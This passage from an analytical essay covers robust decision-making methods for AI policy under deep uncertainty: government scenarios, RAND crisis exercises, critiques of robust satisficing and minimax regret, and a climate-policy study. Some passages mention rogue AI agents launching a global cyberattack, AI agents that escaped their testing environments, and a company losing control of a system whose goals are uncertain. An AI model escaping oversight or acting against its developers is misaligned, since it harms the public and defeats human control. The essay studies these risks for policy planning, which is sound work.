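In two of the new scenarios, progress slows. In "Slow Burn", AI causes less disruption than people expect, and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", more people and firms use AI, and many harms are hard to contain. In two others, AI matches most people at most mental work by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces workers on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, countries and companies race each other at the expense of safety, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

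The office gives no likelihoods for the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policy to each scenario and consider how it would fare. Departments across the government used the earlier set this way.

The scenarios are easy to read, and a department can use them without hiring modelers. They can also include things that are hard to put into equations, such as public trust. But they cover few of the possible futures. The office scores each of its six factors on a five-point scale, which allows 15,625 combinations, although many would be implausible. Each scenario also changes several factors at once. If officials concluded that a policy would fail in "Take-Off", they could not easily tell whether the cause was rapid progress, weak security or the lack of international cooperation. Scenario discovery can separate such causes because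 it uses model runs that combine them in many ways.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put participants in a simulated crisis. Rich Girven, who describes the program for RAND, reports 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of participation. Each session lasts two hours, so the average group had about 13 people. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks the US government for immediate support. Across six sessions, participants repeatedly raised the need for a credible way to check such a claim.

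*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Those who suspected China was behind the attack favored a very different response from those who suspected terrorists or an AI system acting on its own, and the government could not have done both. The participants therefore wanted a much faster way to identify the source of an attack.

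Many participants also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attack came from a rogue AI that had already spread widely. They wanted the government to strengthen critical infrastructure and write a detailed response plan before such a crisis. Stronger infrastructure would help no matter who was behind the attack, which makes it a robust measure in the DMDU sense. It is also the kind of preparation for an AI disaster that Willis and colleagues had thought impractical to plan in advance.

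Four sessions are too few to show how often a given response would succeed, and Smith and colleagues present the results only as an initial view. A discussion can still bring up needs that a modeler might not have thought to include, such as identifying an attacker before choosing a response. An analyst could then add the time this identification takes to a model and vary it.

In his own work on AI, Lempert has instead started from futures that people might want. In *Bezos World or Levelers* (2019), he argued that AI could change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but that much of the policy debate was only about projecting current trends and softening their effects. He explored how AI might make fundamentally different societies possible, including one that would depend on algorithms whose goals differed from those most common at the time.

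Five years later, he helped to run a one-day workshop on the same theme. RAND and the Long Run Institute held it in Washington in June 2024, and *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They used backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working out the steps that could lead to it. The organizers set aside existential risk and asked how AI could help people to flourish.

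The participants split into two groups, and each described a different 2045. In "Rising Choir", billions of people make decisions together through an AI system that combines their opinions. Robots do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. In "The Singularis", people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who have not, and everyone works about ten hours a week. Each group imagined that in 2045 it had written a best-selling book about how its world came about, and a journalist interviewed its spokesperson about it.

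The participants spent much of the morning challenging the scenarios. The "Rising Choir" group doubted, with good reason, that AI would raise productivity twentyfold by 2045, which would require growth of about 15 percent a year. The "Singularis" group did sketch a path, in which patients would first demand AI implants to treat disease or disability, regulators would approve them, and the implants would gradually go beyond treatment. Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, about machines that replaced workers, the booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the power of monopolies.

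The discussions broadened in the afternoon. One group talked about replacing institutions designed for the twentieth century. The other considered how governments could regulate AI when they have little expertise to draw on outside the large technology companies. By the end, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power, and they discussed whether governments might have to regulate AI services as essential utilities.

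Lempert and colleagues believe the history helped widen the discussion, but they had no formal way to measure its effect. The groups might have moved on from criticizing the scenarios in a second session anyway. The organizers suggest comparing workshops with and without the historical cases, and surveying participants before and after. They also think that participants should write their own scenarios, which would probably take two days, and that the scenarios need more detail and data. Most of the 12 participants had some connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute, and the organizers would invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and members of marginalized communities.

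The workshop produced policy themes, such as closer international cooperation and new approaches to monopoly, but it did not test whether any policy would work. An RDM study could do that using the paths the groups proposed.

### Advice for regulators

US agencies usually compare the costs and benefits of a major regulation before they adopt it. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) explains why this is difficult for dangers such as runaway AI. Cost-benefit analysis has established techniques for harms whose probability analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. When analysts can't estimate the probability that well, they may be tempted to leave the catastrophe out or give it little attention. Farber warns that this can seriously distort the result, because leaving out a harm has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero.

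Three researchers, with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote a guide for policymakers that starts from the same problem. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) presented the guide in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026 on a website run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They begin with recent incidents in which AI agents from several leading companies escaped their testing environments. They write that if governments wait for conclusive evidence about such risks, it may come too late to prevent harm.

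The guide's advice is similar to that of DMDU writers. It proposes that policymakers supplement predict-then-act methods by making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course as they learn more. Régis and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks. Advanced AI can help with some of the tasks involved, but people cannot say how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. A government could still require hospitals and power companies to keep working backups, which would be useful whether the number of attacks rose by a tenth or tripled.

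## What are the objections, and how well are they answered?

Philosophers had written little about RDM before *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examined robust satisficing, the rule that RDM's developers tend to favor. Under this rule, a decision maker chooses the policy that gives acceptable results across the widest range of possibilities.

The philosopher John Broome recommends a simpler approach to climate policy, which is to make a best guess at the probabilities, even where the evidence does not settle them, and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because the evidence may be consistent with many probability distributions, and the policy that is best under the best-guess distribution could be disastrous under the others.

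Some rules use the whole set of distributions, but only one or two of those distributions determine the result. For example, one rule ranks each policy by its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. A policy that does well under all the moderate distributions can then lose because of the most pessimistic one. Robust satisficing avoids this by judging each policy by the number of distributions under which it is acceptable.

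### Does counting bring probabilities back in?

To count possibilities, an analyst needs some measure of how much of the range each one takes up. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such measure is really a probability, even though DMDU writers recommend the rule for cases where nobody can justify probabilities. Earlier work supports this worry. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out that their own test of robustness was equivalent to treating every state of the world as equally likely and scoring each result 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

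The satisficing rule works the same way. Let s(a, f) be 1 if action a reaches the threshold in future f, and 0 if it does not. With N futures, the share in which the action succeeds is:

Σ (1/N) × s(a, f)

This is the expected-value formula with every probability set to 1/N.

The invented example of AI regulation shows why this matters. At a threshold of 50, policy C (monitoring and preset tightening) succeeds in three of the four futures and policy B (strict licensing) in two. If an analyst splits future 4, in which progress is fast and the hazard high, into three variants according to which country builds the dangerous system first, the scores stay the same. But C now succeeds in three of six futures and B in four, so B overtakes C.

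The analyst has only raised the weight of future 4 from a quarter to a half, with no new information about AI. If the other three futures share the remaining weight equally, B wins the count whenever future 4 has more than 40 percent of the total weight.

Analysts make a similar choice whenever they set the ranges from which a computer samples. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, describe an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range. In their own tests on a simplified lake model, changing the set of futures greatly changed the policies' robustness scores but had little effect on their ranking. That may not hold elsewhere, as Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water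 resource developments to climate change scenarios*, found important differences between the best designs under different groups of climate scenarios.

Researchers in the field acknowledge the problem. Quinn and colleagues, in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), chose futures for the Colorado River Basin in four ways and got different rankings of how well water users would cope. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes from this work that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems, and advises trying several ways of choosing the futures.

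Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defense for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. Critics can object that weighted distributions seem to combine into a single distribution. Someone who gives equal weight to a 10 percent and a 30 percent chance of disaster has in effect settled on 20 percent. But this follows only if one of the distributions is correct and the weights express how likely each is to be correct. Some philosophers deny that, holding that when the evidence is vague, a reasonable person's beliefs should be equally vague, and that only the whole set of distributions represents such beliefs.

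Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this defense is, partly because DMDU writers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists. The defense fails for analysts who count futures, as is more common in RDM, because exactly one future will happen.

A more practical answer is to acknowledge the weights and vary them. The analyst in the example could report that B overtakes C when the weight on fast and dangerous progress reaches 40 percent, and officials could then argue about whether it deserves that much. Sytsma was at least open about using weights in the study of automation, which defined robustness as a probability.

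Minimax regret depends on each policy's largest regret, not on the number of futures, so it still favors C after the split. But it is very sensitive to which futures the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a fifth future in which progress is fast and the hazard is low, but a false alarm brings C's strict rules into force early and permanently. C then scores 40, the same as B, while policy A (light rules) scores 100. C's largest regret rises from 20 to 60, while B's stays at 60 and A's at 55, so minimax regret now favors A. This holds however unlikely the false alarm is, and even though A scores zero when progress is fast and dangerous.

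### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a concern for robustness should lead anyone to satisfice, that is, to settle for an acceptable policy instead of seeking the best one. An older rule by Martin Starr, which Lempert has cited as an inspiration, selects the policy that is best under the largest share of probability distributions.

One defense of satisficing compares the distributions to voters. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favorite. If 60 percent favor a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent favor the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30. Satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combination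 can vote for both versions. This matters in policy analysis because an analyst can divide almost any policy into variants. Satisficing therefore gives some protection when the policies are divided arbitrarily, but not when the futures are.

Even this protection requires a fixed standard of what is acceptable. RDM analysts often use a limit on regret instead. Regret is measured against the best available policy, so removing one policy from the list can make another acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that decision makers do not want to look foolish in hindsight. The absolute threshold seems better for catastrophic risks, because if every available policy led to the same disaster, they would all have zero regret.

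A threshold has its own drawback, because a near miss and a total failure count the same. In future 4, C scores 35 and A scores 0, and both count as failures. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that another voting method, one without a threshold, might be better than approval voting. They think both of their challenges may have answers, but only if RDM researchers change parts of their usual account of the rule.

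Thorstad has since offered another defense of the methods, arguing in *General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics* (2025) that they are practical procedures for reaching decisions, not theories of what makes a decision right. Someone could believe that the right policy is the one with the highest expected value and still use RDM to look for it, because a full probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem might take too much effort to build, or might fit sparse data so closely that it predicts badly.

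This is a good answer to people who ask why institutions do not simply maximize expected value. But it does not remove the hidden probabilities, since a practical procedure can also use bad weights. It also makes the case for RDM depend on evidence that the procedure works. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is little such evidence for long-term policy because nobody has yet seen the results.

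Simulations can provide some evidence about which decision rule works best, but the answer depends on how analysts judge success. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares rules for deciding when to replace a bus engine if the estimates of future mileage may be wrong. Treating the estimates as correct gave the best average result when every possible set of true probabilities got equal weight. A moderately cautious rule gave the best worst-case result.

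### Should analysts put a number on AI risk?

The best argument for giving probabilities of an AI catastrophe is that decision makers cannot avoid relying on them. In the invented example, monitoring has a higher expected value than light rules only if the chance of fast, dangerous progress is above about 9 percent. An official who declines to give a figure still has to choose between the two policies, and so in effect judges whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Other people can challenge a stated figure and compare it with the figures for other dangers.

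Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) discusses a related argument that requires only a rough probability. If one credible model implies extremely high stakes, the argument goes, then 1 percent confidence in it is enough to make the expected stakes high, no matter how many other models imply low ones. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

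The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the probability, which has less evidence behind it than any other figure in the calculation. If the chance were 0.01 percent, the expected loss would be 800,000. A government could also accept that the stakes are high and still not know which policy would reduce the danger. Using minimax regret instead does not help, because it ignores probability and so can give an extreme future even more influence.

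The objection to using such probabilities in policy is that nobody can check them. Weather forecasters who give a 10 percent chance of rain on thousands of days can see whether it rains on a tenth of them. It would take hundreds of comparable cases to show whether 1 percent or 3 percent was the better estimate of a rare event, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count. An excellent record of forecasting elections does not show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

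Ignorance does not justify treating the possibilities as equally likely. Suppose an official cannot say whether open or restricted access to AI models would be safer. If the official thought the chances were exactly equal, slight evidence for open access would be enough to make it seem the safer option. But such evidence would probably leave the official just as unsure, which suggests that the official never held a 50–50 belief.

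Available risk estimates can also be too close to the switching point to settle a decision. In the earlier calculation from Sytsma's growth estimates, giving up AI agents became worthwhile at a level of risk close to the medians in the surveys of AI researchers, 2 and 5 percent. The surveys would not have settled that decision even if they had asked about exactly that kind of catastrophe.

Rough estimates can still be useful when all the credible ones fall on the same side of the value at which the preferred policy would change, but they are a poor basis for calculating a single best policy.

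### Using expected value and regret together

Analysts can also use probabilities for the uncertainties they understand fairly well and a different rule for the rest. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, did this for climate policy. They built 100 models by combining published accounts of four things: population, growth and emissions; the climate's response; the cost of cutting emissions; and the economic damage from warming. Their procedure was as follows:

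1. Within each model, they assigned probabilities to the uncertain inputs and found the policy with the highest expected welfare. This gave them 100 candidate policies.
2. They tested every candidate in all 100 models, again averaging over the inputs within each model.
3. They chose the candidate whose largest regret in any model was lowest, without assigning probabilities to the models.

The chosen policy ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Its expected peak warming ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the model, while some combinations of policy and model reached 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that would maximize expected welfare if all 100 models were equally likely, and that policy ended emissions nearly thirty years later.

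Fast cuts did well because cutting too little usually caused more regret than cutting too much. On average, emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the best amount caused four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tons less. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth, so the result depends heavily on including those models, just as the result in the invented example depended on including the false alarm.

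Refusing to treat the models as equally likely cannot explain the whole thirty-year gap. Rennels and colleagues found that the policy with the lowest average regret also ended emissions in 2050, even though an average gives every model equal weight. If regret is simply a shortfall in welfare, the candidate with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare. Some of the gap must therefore come from how the study scales regret, or from the absence of the equal-probability policy among the 100 candidates.

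The study also includes few alternative assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, so it may understate the regret from cutting too fast. Its policies do not change as people learn more.

### Late warnings and missing dangers

Adaptive plans fail if the warning comes too late. This is a greater problem when the danger grows by doubling than when it grows at a steady rate, as the sea level did in the earlier example. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system becomes dangerous at a score of 8 on some test, and that new rules take 18 months to bring into force. If scores double every six months, the government must start work on the rules when scores reach 1. If they double every three months, it must start at one-eighth, when the system may look harmless and false alarms are more likely. Companies and governments may also keep their most advanced systems secret, so outsiders see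 the warning only when they should already be responding.

Some harms are also irreversible, so planners cannot correct course afterward. They can prepare by paying for protection before any warning appears and by delaying irreversible steps, but both are expensive if the danger never comes. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies from engineering, the military and other fields, many of which do not need a precise forecast. The strategies include several layers of defense, systems that contain damage automatically, and contingency plans for recovery, though recovery plans only help if someone is left to carry them out. The collection shows that people in different fields rely on such measures, but not how well they would work against AI.

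A model may also leave out the danger that matters, as the Channel Tunnel forecasts left out budget airlines, and Reed notes that analysts often take their model's credibility for granted. RDM encourages participants to add new futures and policies as they go, but they will still miss some. A policy that holds up in every known future might also do better in an unknown one, just as a bridge with a wide safety margin may survive a load its designers never imagined. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this kind of argument but are not sure they would endorse it. It is weakest when the unforeseen danger is different in kind from the known ones. For example, rules that work well against criminals who misuse AI may do nothing about a system that acts on its own.

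Sharing a model can make such gaps worse. If several think tanks save money by adapting the same model, they may all overlook the same danger, whereas groups working separately would be more likely to make different mistakes. AI companies could also study a public model to anticipate what its users will propose. Separate teams could build rival models and test each other's policies, but this would cost more.

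### What a detailed story can add

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, proposes a different test. It challenges a policy's advocates to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to explain what happens next and whether the people involved would really act that way.

One of the project's examples is legal liability for AI developers. In *AI 2027*, an American company is using a powerful system to speed up its own research but is not sure that the system shares the company's goals. It could lose control of the system if it continues, or lose its two-month lead over a Chinese competitor if it stops. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma. The project accepts that liability could still be useful against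 other dangers or as part of a larger plan.

The project also found a gap in its own proposals this way. In a later scenario, its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. They realized that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added an urgent program to develop it.

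Thousands of model runs could miss a gap like this if the modeler assumes that countries keep their agreements, because every run would then contain the same mistake. A writer who has to explain why each country complies is more likely to notice it. Writing a story can also show that a proposal has little content. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI, for instance, would have to say in the story who makes the decisions and how.

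The project acknowledges that a story follows only one path, that readers may not be able to tell which details matter, and that people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it vividly. It considers becoming too attached to one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, so it writes several and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Several stories may still not be enough. Hadjimichael (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, argues that traditional scenarios in water planning often miss important dynamics, and uses exploratory modelling to find which storylines to develop.
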